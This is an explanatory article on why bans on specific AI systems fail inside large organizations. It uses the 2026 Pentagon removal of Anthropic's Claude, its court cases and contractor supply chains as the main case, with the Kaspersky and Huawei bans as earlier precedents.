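# Why bans on specific AI systems inside large organizations often fail in practice

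## What counts as a ban on an AI system, and what counts as failure?

In February 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Two weeks after the deadline, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about a tenth of the military's classified work still had to move to other models.

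A ban on an AI system is an order that forbids an organization, its staff or its contractors to buy or use a named product. Organizations issue bans for different reasons. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) recounts how Samsung barred its staff from generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The Pentagon issued its ban after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

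A model like Claude reaches its users through several companies that resell it in different forms, and a ban that on paper involves one customer and one product usually blocks only some of these routes. People also say "the ban failed" about very different events, such as a contractor finishing the removal a month late or an analyst secretly continuing to use a private account.

### Four kinds of ban

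What an order forbids decides who has to act on it.

| What the order forbids | Who usually issues it | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the product | A purchasing authority or finance department | Contracting officers and buyers, who cancel contracts or decline to renew them |
| Use by staff | The head of the organization | Every employee, with managers checking |
| Presence on official devices and systems | The chief information officer or the security department | IT administrators, who uninstall software and block connections |
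| Use by contractors | The customer, through the terms of its contracts | The contractors, which have to pass the order on to their own staff and suppliers |

The US government tried all four on Anthropic within a month. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, removed Anthropic from the schedule that agencies buy from, according to a bulletin from the law firm Taft, *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). CBS News reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed a memo on removing the products from military systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Michigan Public's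 *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

Each of these orders has gaps. A ban on buying a system does not cover what the organization has already paid for or what employees buy themselves. A ban on using it on the organization's devices does not cover personal ones. One official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether the work at home was government work, so the remark may describe a breach or just be a complaint about slow software. In either case, administrators of military computers could not have prevented the official from using Claude at home.

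A ban is even harder to define for contractors, because the customer has to specify which part of another company's business it covers. Hegseth's post covered all commercial dealings with Anthropic, while Davies's memo a week later covered work related to Defense Department contracts. A defense firm that used Claude only for marketing brochures would violate the post but not the memo. Anthropic argued that the law permitted only the narrower reading, and some firms seem to have acted on it. The managing partner of J2 Ventures, an investor in defense start-ups, said in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that ten of its portfolio companies had backed off Claude "for defense use cases".

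In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could drop Claude and choose another supplier, but could not turn a contract dispute into orders that other agencies cut ties with Anthropic or that contractors give up unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The ruling did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (a finding that a supplier endangers national security) under a second law, and a different court was reviewing that designation. Still, the ruling means an organization may have a stronger legal basis for stopping its own use of a product than for stopping anyone else's.

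A ban on contractors also has no effect until they apply it to their own staff. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that contracting officers had 30 days to notify the Pentagon's contractors, which then had to certify full compliance by the deadline. To certify honestly, a contractor has to forbid its employees to use the product, and Capital Brief described firms doing so within about a week of the announcement. A contractor may also have to bind its subcontractors, usually through a flow-down clause, which repeats the prohibition in the subcontract. At each level, the customer receives a signed certification that often only the signer has checked.

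### The chain from developer to user

There may be two more companies and a piece of software between the company that trains a model and the person who uses it. The developer trains the model and produces its weights, the numbers that make it up. An integrator builds another company's model into a larger product and sells it to the final user. A host runs the computers on which the model operates, and may be the developer, a cloud company, an integrator or the customer. The user opens an application and may not know which model it uses.

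For much of the Pentagon's classified work, the developer was Anthropic, the integrator was the data-analysis company Palantir, the application was Palantir's Maven Smart System, and the users were military staff. On the day of the ban, a Fortune profile of Michael (2026) described Claude as deeply embedded in defense work through contractors like Palantir and cited a Defense One report that removing it could take months.

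Companies in such a chain deal mainly with the companies directly above and below them. US forces reportedly used Claude through Palantir in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir how it had been used, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). If that account is right, the developer had to ask the integrator what the user had done with its model. A customer that wants to enforce a ban similarly has to rely on the integrator to find out whether it is still using the developer's model.

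If an agency tells its staff to stop using a model and they close their accounts with the developer, a writing assistant or coding tool from another vendor may still send their text to that model without any sign of it on screen. Cancelling the agency's contract with the developer does not end the vendor's own contract, which continues until someone sends an order to the vendor. This is why Taft advised contractors to look for Claude inside third-party platforms as well as for direct connections to Anthropic.

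Blocking the developer's web address is not enough either. Canale and Soulis, who study how to detect AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) on company computers, list the routes by which software can reach a model:

- the developer's own interface;
- a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which resells the model under the customer's own address;
- an aggregator, which offers hundreds of models from many developers behind a single address;
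- a gateway or relay, which passes requests along and may have an innocuous name;
- a copy on the user's own machine, which produces no outside traffic at all.

Users can run a local copy only if the developer has published the model's weights, and Anthropic has not published Claude's. The other routes are still available for Claude, and in most agents users can switch between them by changing one setting.

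It is not always clear what counts as the banned product. The Star reported a worry that contractors would struggle to ensure that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software, and rival companies' coding tools now support it too. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's count that found at least one server for the protocol in about half of nearly 10,000 developers' environments. Many of those servers will be other people's code, but an order to remove everything that comes from Anthropic, read literally, would require administrators to check them all, including those on machines that have never used Claude.

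### Five outcomes that people call failure

Residual use is continued use of a banned product after the ban's deadline, whether or not anyone permitted it. It can happen because removal is late or incomplete, staff hide their use, or the organization grants an exemption. A ban can also fail without residual use if people replace the product with something riskier.

Showing that a system was removed late requires knowing both the deadline and the day use stopped. The deadline can be harder to establish. Breaking Defense (2026) traced three deadlines for Claude: 27 August under Hegseth's original order, 2 September under Davies's March memo, and 29 September under a nearly identical memo that Davies signed on 2 April. When Michael gave his estimate on 10 September, the remaining tenth of the work had missed the first two deadlines but not the third.

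Nobody can tell incomplete removal from late removal until someone declares the job done. To show that removal was incomplete, an investigator needs a list of every system that contained the product and a check of each one after the declared end. Michael's 90% figure is much weaker evidence, because he didn't say in his remark whether he was counting systems, users or volume of work. Lists also have gaps, because, as Canale and Soulis point out, an inventory records installed products and can miss a script of a few dozen lines that calls a model but has no installer. They cite one vendor's claim that security teams see roughly a third of the AI in their organizations.

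Hidden use, in which staff carry on without permission and without saying so, is a form of shadow IT. Silic and Back, quoted by Canale and Soulis, define shadow IT as any hardware, software or other solution that employees use inside the organization and that has "not received any formal IT department approval". Shadow AI is shadow IT in which the unapproved tool is an AI system. Neither term requires a ban. An employee who never asked about a tool is using shadow IT just as much as one whose employer said no, so surveys of shadow AI don't measure defiance of bans. The official who uses Claude at home is a borderline case, covered by the definition only if some of that work comes back to the office.

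Official records reveal almost no hidden use because the people involved keep it out of them. The remaining evidence comes from anonymous surveys, such as one from 2025 in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's policies, and from technical traces on devices and networks. These traces are incomplete. Canale and Soulis built a detector that scans Windows computers every hour, and in their trials on a single workstation, about one scan in three detected an agent that ran only intermittently. An agent that runs entirely on a cloud company's computers leaves no trace on the laptop.

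Exempted use is far easier to document, because an exemption, or waiver, is formal written permission to keep using a banned product. In the Pentagon's case, only Davies could grant one, and only for mission-critical activities, CBS News reported. Whether this counts as failure is a matter of judgement. The organization has followed its own rules, but if it banned the product as dangerous, exempting the most critical work leaves the danger where it would do the most harm. Davies's memo allowed such exemptions, yet it also told officials to remove Claude first from the systems that support critical missions, according to The Star.

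A ban can remove every copy of a system and still lead people to replace it with something riskier. Counting the remaining copies can't detect this. Detecting it requires evidence of what people switched to and how the new tool compares on the risk that prompted the ban. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he was defending the migration, and neither preference nor speed is a measure of risk. Companies usually fear that staff who lose one tool will paste the same documents into a free public chatbot, which is how Samsung's trouble began. Canale and Soulis cite a modelling study of staff who bring their own AI tools to work, in which prohibition left the risk close to its baseline level. That result depends on the parameters the study's designers chose, and they did not observe it in any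 organization.

### Access, use and how often bans fail

Much of the evidence on bans concerns access to a product, such as an active contract, a licence, an account or an installed program. Use means that somebody sends work to the model. A licence can run for a year without anyone logging in. Configuration files on a laptop are evidence that someone set up an agent, but they stay there when it is not running. An agency can also close every account it owns while its employees keep their private ones. Purchase records therefore overstate use in some places and miss it in others. The best evidence of use is a log of requests to the model. The host is best placed to keep this log, and it may be neither the organization that issued the ban nor the developer.

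Nobody has measured what share of bans fail. Doing so would require a list of bans that included the quiet ones, and a decision about which of the five outcomes count as failure. The available evidence consists of documented cases and surveys. The cases are a skewed sample, because reporters follow a public quarrel like the Pentagon's but have nothing to write about when a company drops a tool without any trouble. The surveys count employees rather than bans, and they tend to cover policy violations in general. Failures can also go unnoticed. A review of 107 studies, which Canale and Soulis also cite, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT, so some bans that look successful to executives probably are not. The claim that bans "often" fail means that similar failures recur across the documented cases and that a large share of employees admit to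 breaking rules on AI; the actual failure rate could be high or fairly low.

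## What happened when the Pentagon banned Claude?

### From contract to ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit Anthropic later filed in California. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In July 2025 the company announced a $200 million defense contract, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. In a Reuters story carried by the radio station WDEZ in March 2026, officials familiar with Claude's use described adoption as strong.

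The contract included Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibited the two uses later in dispute, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two, because it did not believe Claude was safe for either purpose.

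The two sides were close on paper, and their argument was largely about whether a supplier could hold the military to limits on its use of AI. Emil Michael said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred AI from domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and added, as Michigan Public reported, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract as well. It complained that the Pentagon's compromise wording came with legalese that would allow the safeguards "to be disregarded at will", according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

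On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to keep using and the second that it was too important to lose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

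### The order and the war

In a post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Civilian agencies therefore had to stop at once, while the department whose contract had caused the dispute had six months. The war with Iran began the day after the post.

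By 5 March, unnamed sources were telling reporters that the military had used Claude in the war, according to *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). Claude was probably in use within hours of Trump's order, since nobody could have removed it overnight, but these accounts only place it in the war's first week. A source with direct knowledge told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift large volumes of intelligence reports, finding patterns and summarizing the reports faster than an analyst could (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

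Better evidence came on 17 March from a named official, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), he estimated that it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran. The article paraphrases him, so the words about Iran may be the reporter's, but they match what the anonymous sources said.

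The military was permitted to use Claude during the grace period, although the words "Despite Federal Ban" in the title of Ticong's article suggest that it defied the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's file on Anthropic's second lawsuit, the Pentagon even required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while prohibiting other contractors from using it. Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations, and described "productive conversations" with the Pentagon about a smooth transition.

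The wartime use is better evidence of how prepared the Pentagon was. On the day of the order, it had no working substitute on its classified systems. Elon Musk's xAI had won approval for classified settings only that week, and OpenAI announced a deal hours after the ban. In March, CBS News still described Anthropic as the only company whose models were deployed on those systems. If Stanley's estimate was right, the replacement could not begin before the second half of April, about seven weeks into the 26.

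Some contractors had less to do to comply. Lockheed Martin announced that it would follow the order and expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). By contrast, Michael told Vincent in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called that a mistake.

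The formal designation came several days after the posts, and sources date it differently. An order in the second lawsuit, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), dates the Pentagon's decision to 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced it on 5 March. Microsoft's lawyers, like Anthropic, read the designation's scope narrowly and concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

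### Why the deadline moved

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reports that after a six-month deadline was set on 27 February, two Pentagon memos each set a new date, and the Air Force Research Laboratory then set an earlier one for its own contractors.

| Order | Date issued | Removal due |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | 27 August |
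| Kirsten Davies's first memo, to the whole department | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, to the whole department | 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors | 9 July | 1 September, with a list of all uses due by 1 August |

The first shift, of six days, occurred because Davies allowed 180 days and counted them from the date of her memo, a week after Hegseth's post. The second shift, of 27 days, had a different cause.

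On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, who was hearing the California lawsuit, issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a court decides the case. The injunction blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and one of the two supply-chain risk designations, according to Mondaq's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. It barred the Pentagon from issuing or maintaining instructions that carried out Hegseth's directive or that designation. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could appeal. The delay ended on 2 April, the date on Davies's second memo.

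The memos' wording fits too. Davies had justified the first memo by calling Anthropic's AI "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Breaking Defense found that the second was almost identical but dropped that phrase. The government told Lin that the 2 April memo was one of its steps to comply with the injunction, and that the Pentagon would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). Lin had already noted in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that everyone, Anthropic included, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look for another supplier.

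So the injunction very probably explains the second memo. Davies kept the removal order but dropped the justification that the court had blocked. Like the first memo, the new one counted 180 days from its own date, which moved the deadline four weeks later. It's less clear that the deadline had to move, since Davies could perhaps have written 2 September into the new text. The extra time may have been an accident of copying the old memo, or a relief to officials who were only now starting to install replacements. The Pentagon did not answer Breaking Defense's request for comment.

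April must have been confusing for contractors. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic blacklisting blocked for now*, the government's report to Lin also described rescinding earlier guidance, restoring access to Anthropic's products and directing contractors to reinstate its services. The summary does not separate the Pentagon from the other agencies, so it is unclear whether any military user got Claude back, or had lost it in the first place. A contractor that obeyed every instruction might have stopped using Claude in March, reinstated it in April and removed it again in the summer.

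The order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. It was less than a page long, and Breaking Defense found no explanation for the delay. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which runs much of the service's research through outside companies, sent its formal notice to contractors on 9 July, when 98 of the 180 days had passed.

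The laboratory gave its contractors 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and 54 days to remove them. It set the removal date four weeks before the department's deadline to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. Some contractors had heard earlier, since the laboratory told those who had already replied to disregard the notice. Even so, more than half of the grace period could pass before formal instructions reached the companies with the hardest searches, those whose purchased software might contain Claude. These companies also had a reason to wait, because a judge might order the government to reverse the ban.

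### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had issued designations under two laws. In Lin's court, the company challenged the directives and the designation made under a defense procurement statute. The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review actions under that law.

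Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, the day Hegseth's original six months ended. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment, due process and the law on how agencies make decisions. The judgment cancelled the first designation, the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. Lin refused the government's request to suspend the judgment for a week.

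In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing the government, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model. The evidence included the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential, and the fact that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after the ban, writing "we are very close here".

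That last detail matters for the ban as well as the lawsuit, because people who have to spend months removing a product will probably work less urgently if their leadership may buy it back. Officials kept sending mixed signals into September. On 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Axios "We trust Anthropic". The next day Michael posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk for the department and the defense industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

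Michael was relying on the second designation, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing Claude as a security risk, because restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

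The courts reached different conclusions partly because they applied different statutes. Critics of the designation had objected in March that federal law defines a supply-chain risk as something "an adversary" might do. The 2018 act refers to "any person", so it can more easily cover a domestic company acting openly. The statutes don't explain why the courts disagreed about motive, though. Lin saw the designation as punishment for speech, while Katsas saw it as the result of a failed negotiation.

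The two rulings are fairly compatible on the ban itself. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin's limits on going further still apply. Neither court required the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so the lawsuits can explain why the countdown restarted and the ban's scope narrowed, but not why removal took months.

Both cases were still open in the fall. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction was pending in the Ninth Circuit as of October. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not answered by 20 November, and the September ruling stands until it acts. Morse (2026), in *The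 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast.

### When did the Pentagon stop using Claude?

Michael gave the most detailed account on 10 September. He added to the estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved, saying that all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago" and that the rest would be done by the end of the month, Vincent reported. On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS's *Face the Nation* that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced", with no operational impact. Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as the replacements, along with models whose weights anyone can download,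 such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

The two statements are compatible. If the last tenth moved on schedule, Michael's forecast came true and Sankar was describing the result. But Sankar gave no date and spoke twelve days after the deadline, so the work could have finished on time or a week late. It is also unclear which systems he meant. Palantir can see which models run inside its own products but has no obvious way of knowing which remain in other contractors' systems.

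Both men also had reasons to describe the change as quick and painless. Michael had led the public defense of the negotiations and was accountable for the migration. Sankar's company, Palantir, sells the ability to switch between models, and he credited that ability with driving its commercial growth.

"Months ago" is hard to date precisely even for Maven, the best-documented system. Stanley's estimate in March rules out a start before the second half of April. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that on 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across classified systems. If Maven had already moved by then and the tests were for other systems, the military replaced Claude in a wartime targeting system within about three months of the order. Otherwise Maven moved in the summer, Michael's "months"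 were two or three, and the replacement took four or five months.

Public evidence leaves several other questions open. Michael's 90% covered only classified work, not unclassified systems or the contractors' own networks. The laboratory's contractors reported their own use of Anthropic's products through an online form. Without request logs from the hosts, the evidence for the end date comes from people who wanted the removal to look complete.

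### How the case measures up

Of the five outcomes that people call failure, late removal has the best support. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline Hegseth had announced, the Pentagon had not finished removing Claude. Whether it also missed its final deadline is unknown. It would be unfair to call the final deadline a trick, because a court had blocked the grounds for the earlier memo, but the first deadline still matters because it was the one that everyone outside the department had heard. Seven months instead of six is a modest overrun for removing a model that the military was using in a war when the order came.

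Public evidence doesn't establish whether the Pentagon removed Claude completely. Claude might remain in an application that nobody listed, and no public source describes a check that would have found it. The evidence of hidden use is even weaker, consisting only of one official who preferred Claude at home. The Pentagon had allowed most of the use that made headlines, and because that use took place during the grace period, no exemption is needed to explain it. If Michael was right that Maven moved well before the other systems, the order of removal also followed Davies's instruction to begin with the systems behind critical missions.

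Whether the ban led to the last outcome, replacement by something riskier, depends on which risk is meant. The Pentagon said it feared that a supplier's restrictions could stop a model in the middle of an operation. Its new suppliers had agreed to "lawful" use without Anthropic's two exceptions, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said he shared the same red lines, and OpenAI later had to amend its agreements with the Pentagon. Switching suppliers may therefore have reduced that risk less than the dispute implied. The military is clearly better off having several models to choose from, because no single company's refusal would leave it without one. But by Michael's own account, relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, so the Pentagon could have corrected it without a ban.

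## How does a banned product stay inside other suppliers' systems?

The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026). Removing the model therefore meant changing another company's product, which tens of thousands of people used and some had adapted to their own work.

### What Palantir had to change

Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, radar and documents on a single map, and lets an officer go from spotting a target to ordering a strike without switching programs. The think tank CSIS's explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, relying on Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months.

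Much of Maven does not involve Claude. For example, separate computer-vision models find vehicles and buildings in images. Claude worked in a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which passes a user's request to a language model and returns the answer to Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain places.

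That made it possible to use Maven without Claude. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would do this, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. CSIS mentions no other language model in Maven up to that point, so the Marines may have had to go without the features that needed a language model until a replacement arrived.

Replacing Claude without losing those features involved the model, the material built around it, the system's security approval and the people who used it.

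Palantir's commercial customers choose a model from a catalog. On a classified network the catalog is short, because the network is isolated, so someone has to install each model inside it, and the government has to approve each one. Claude became available on classified networks through a partnership Palantir announced in November 2024. Emil Michael said of the alternatives, "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily".

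Maven used prompts, the written instructions that tell the model how to do a task, and workflows, which link several tasks in a series. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of these had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). CSIS found no public confirmation that the government used Claude Code in Maven, so the claim is plausible but depends on anonymous sources. Developers usually adjust a prompt until one model handles it well. A different model may answer the same prompt in another format or overlook a condition, and the next step of the workflow then fails or continues with bad data.

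Palantir probably did not write all of this material itself. Maven includes a tool that lets organizations set up their own AI assistants, and another for building functions on a language model without writing code. A unit that built an assistant and tested it only on Claude has to test it again on the new model. Pentagon developers complained in March that they would lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data if they had to switch, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times.

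The replacement also needs security approval before it can run on a classified system. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

Users' habits probably take longest to change. People who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check, and Kahn expects them to keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Users who had built the most customized workflows are the most exposed to this problem. It gives a careful commander a reason to run the old and new models side by side for a while, which keeps Claude in the system.

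### How long does a replacement take?

"It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when one system replaces another.

The two estimates are compatible because they cover different work. The Palantir source meant the technical work of installing another model and pointing AIP at it. Saunders meant the wait for permission to use the replacement on a military network. He was also talking about replacing a whole system, and reviewers may have less to examine when only one component of an approved system changes.

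By Michael's account, Maven moved much faster than that, within about five months of the order. None of the officials quoted has explained how the Pentagon did this so quickly. It may have reused Maven's existing approval, shortened the reviews or put Maven at the front of the queue. Vincent describes the whole migration as "fast-tracked", and a wartime targeting system under a direct order from the defense secretary would be an obvious candidate for special treatment.

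So 12 to 18 months is better understood as the normal wait than as a technical minimum. It may still be about right for a minor system that no senior official is asking about. Michael didn't say which systems made up the tenth of classified work that was still waiting in September.

A fast swap also doesn't prove that everything built on Claude worked as well afterwards. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the change had no operational impact, but one Pentagon official told Reuters in March that staff were already doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Excel. The official may have meant systems other than Maven, and the problem may have been temporary.

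### Why a buyer may not know which model a product uses

Claude was easy to find in Maven because Palantir had announced that it was there. The Air Force Research Laboratory's contractors had a harder job. The laboratory's notice of 9 July asked them to find every product or service in their systems that was "provided by" Anthropic or any of its subsidiaries and affiliates. Breaking Defense pointed out that software companies often subcontract to one another or work as partners, so the person using an application may not know that it depends on Anthropic.

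The difficulty depends partly on how the software reaches the model. Canale and Soulis describe where requests go on each route, and the table's last column follows from their description.

| Route | Where the requests go | Who can tell which model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | The developer's address | The developer, the account holder and often anyone monitoring the network |
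| Cloud reseller | An address at the cloud company under the customer's own name | The cloud company and whoever set up the account |
| Aggregator | The aggregator's address, whatever the model | The aggregator and the account holder |
| Gateway or relay | Any address its operator chooses | The operator |
| Local copy | Nowhere outside the machine | Whoever administers the machine |

Canale and Soulis write about programs on an organization's own computers, where an administrator can at least read the settings. When an organization buys an online service, the vendor's servers send the request to the model, so the customer's network records show only the connection to the vendor. The vendor can also change models from month to month, or send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to Claude, so an answer about which model it uses may be correct in July and wrong by September.

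A contractor therefore has to ask its vendors, and they may have to ask theirs. The law firm Mayer Brown's bulletin *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published three days after the ban, described the standard contract clause for exclusion orders under the 2018 supply-chain act. The clause requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry", report anything it finds within three business days and send a plan for correcting it within ten. The same duties apply to subcontractors at every level.

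Mayer Brown wrote before the government had named its legal basis, and it isn't clear that this clause governed the laboratory's request. But the clause shows how little searching a federal rule can require. The acquisition regulations define a reasonable inquiry as one that looks for information already in the company's possession, without requiring an audit. If a vendor never disclosed which model its product uses, a contractor can search its own files and truthfully report that it found nothing. The customer can't distinguish that report from one by a contractor whose systems don't contain Claude.

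Even a small failure rate per system can make complete removal unlikely across many systems. If an organization has 40 systems that contain a banned product, and each has a 95% chance of complete removal, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are clean is 0.95^40, or about 13%. On average, two systems would still contain the product. To have a 90% chance that none does, the organization would need a success rate of about 99.7% on each system.

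Real systems are not independent. If all 40 use the same vendor's component, the product may be removed from all of them or none. The chance that no system still contains it could then be as high as 95%, with a 5% chance that all 40 do. The calculation also assumes that the organization has listed every system. A 41st system that nobody listed has almost no chance of being cleaned, however carefully staff treat the rest.

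### Kaspersky: quick searches and a gap for embedded code

US agencies had the same problem in 2017 with a simpler product. On 13 September the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, because it feared the Russian government could exploit the software. Fortune (2017) reported that agencies had 30 days to identify the software and 90 days to stop using it, but the department's announcement told them only to begin carrying out their removal plans at 90 days.

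Jeanette Manfra, the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, told a House hearing on 14 November that 96 of 102 agencies had reported back. About 15% had found Kaspersky software, or roughly 14 agencies if the percentage refers to those that had replied. Most of them had received it as part of a larger package of security services and had never chosen it themselves, according to Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017).

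These figures show that agencies searched quickly, since 94% had reported within about two months, but they are much weaker evidence about removal. The 15% is the share of agencies that had the software before the order. It doesn't show how many computers were involved or how many had been cleaned by November, so it can't confirm what The Register's headline, *US Homeland Security says hardly any Kaspersky software left on federal networks* (2017), suggests about the job being nearly finished.

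The department relied heavily on what agencies told it. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later found that DHS had checked agencies' reported actions for only some of its cybersecurity directives and had no strategy for choosing which reports to check.

The directive also left a gap for embedded code, which is where a ban on an AI model is weakest. The web version, CISA's *BOD 17-01*, lists Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products among the exceptions, so an agency could follow every instruction and still run that code inside another company's security product. Congress closed the gap in a defense act signed that December, which prohibited federal use of anything "developed or provided, in whole or in part" by Kaspersky. That prohibition took effect on 1 October 2018, so embedded code was allowed for more than nine months longer than the branded software.

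Kaspersky's software was still fairly easy to find, because antivirus programs run on the customer's own computers and have known file names that an administrator can scan for on thousands of machines at once. When a vendor's server calls Claude, the customer has no file to scan for.

### Huawei, Hikvision and a false label

Congress wrote a much broader ban in 2018. Section 889 of that year's defense authorization act covers telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and certain security uses of equipment from three others, including the camera maker Hikvision. It took effect in two parts:

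- From 13 August 2019, federal agencies could not buy a system that used the equipment as a "substantial or essential component".
- From 13 August 2020, they could not sign or renew contracts with a company that used such a system itself, even in work unrelated to the government.

The second part reaches about as far into a contractor's private business as Hegseth tried to with his post about Anthropic, but it has an act of Congress behind it. Yet it applies only to the main contractor, because the standard contract clause requires that contractor to pass the first part on to its subcontractors but not the second. A subcontractor can keep Hikvision cameras in its own warehouse as long as it doesn't supply them to the government. There are also exceptions and waivers.

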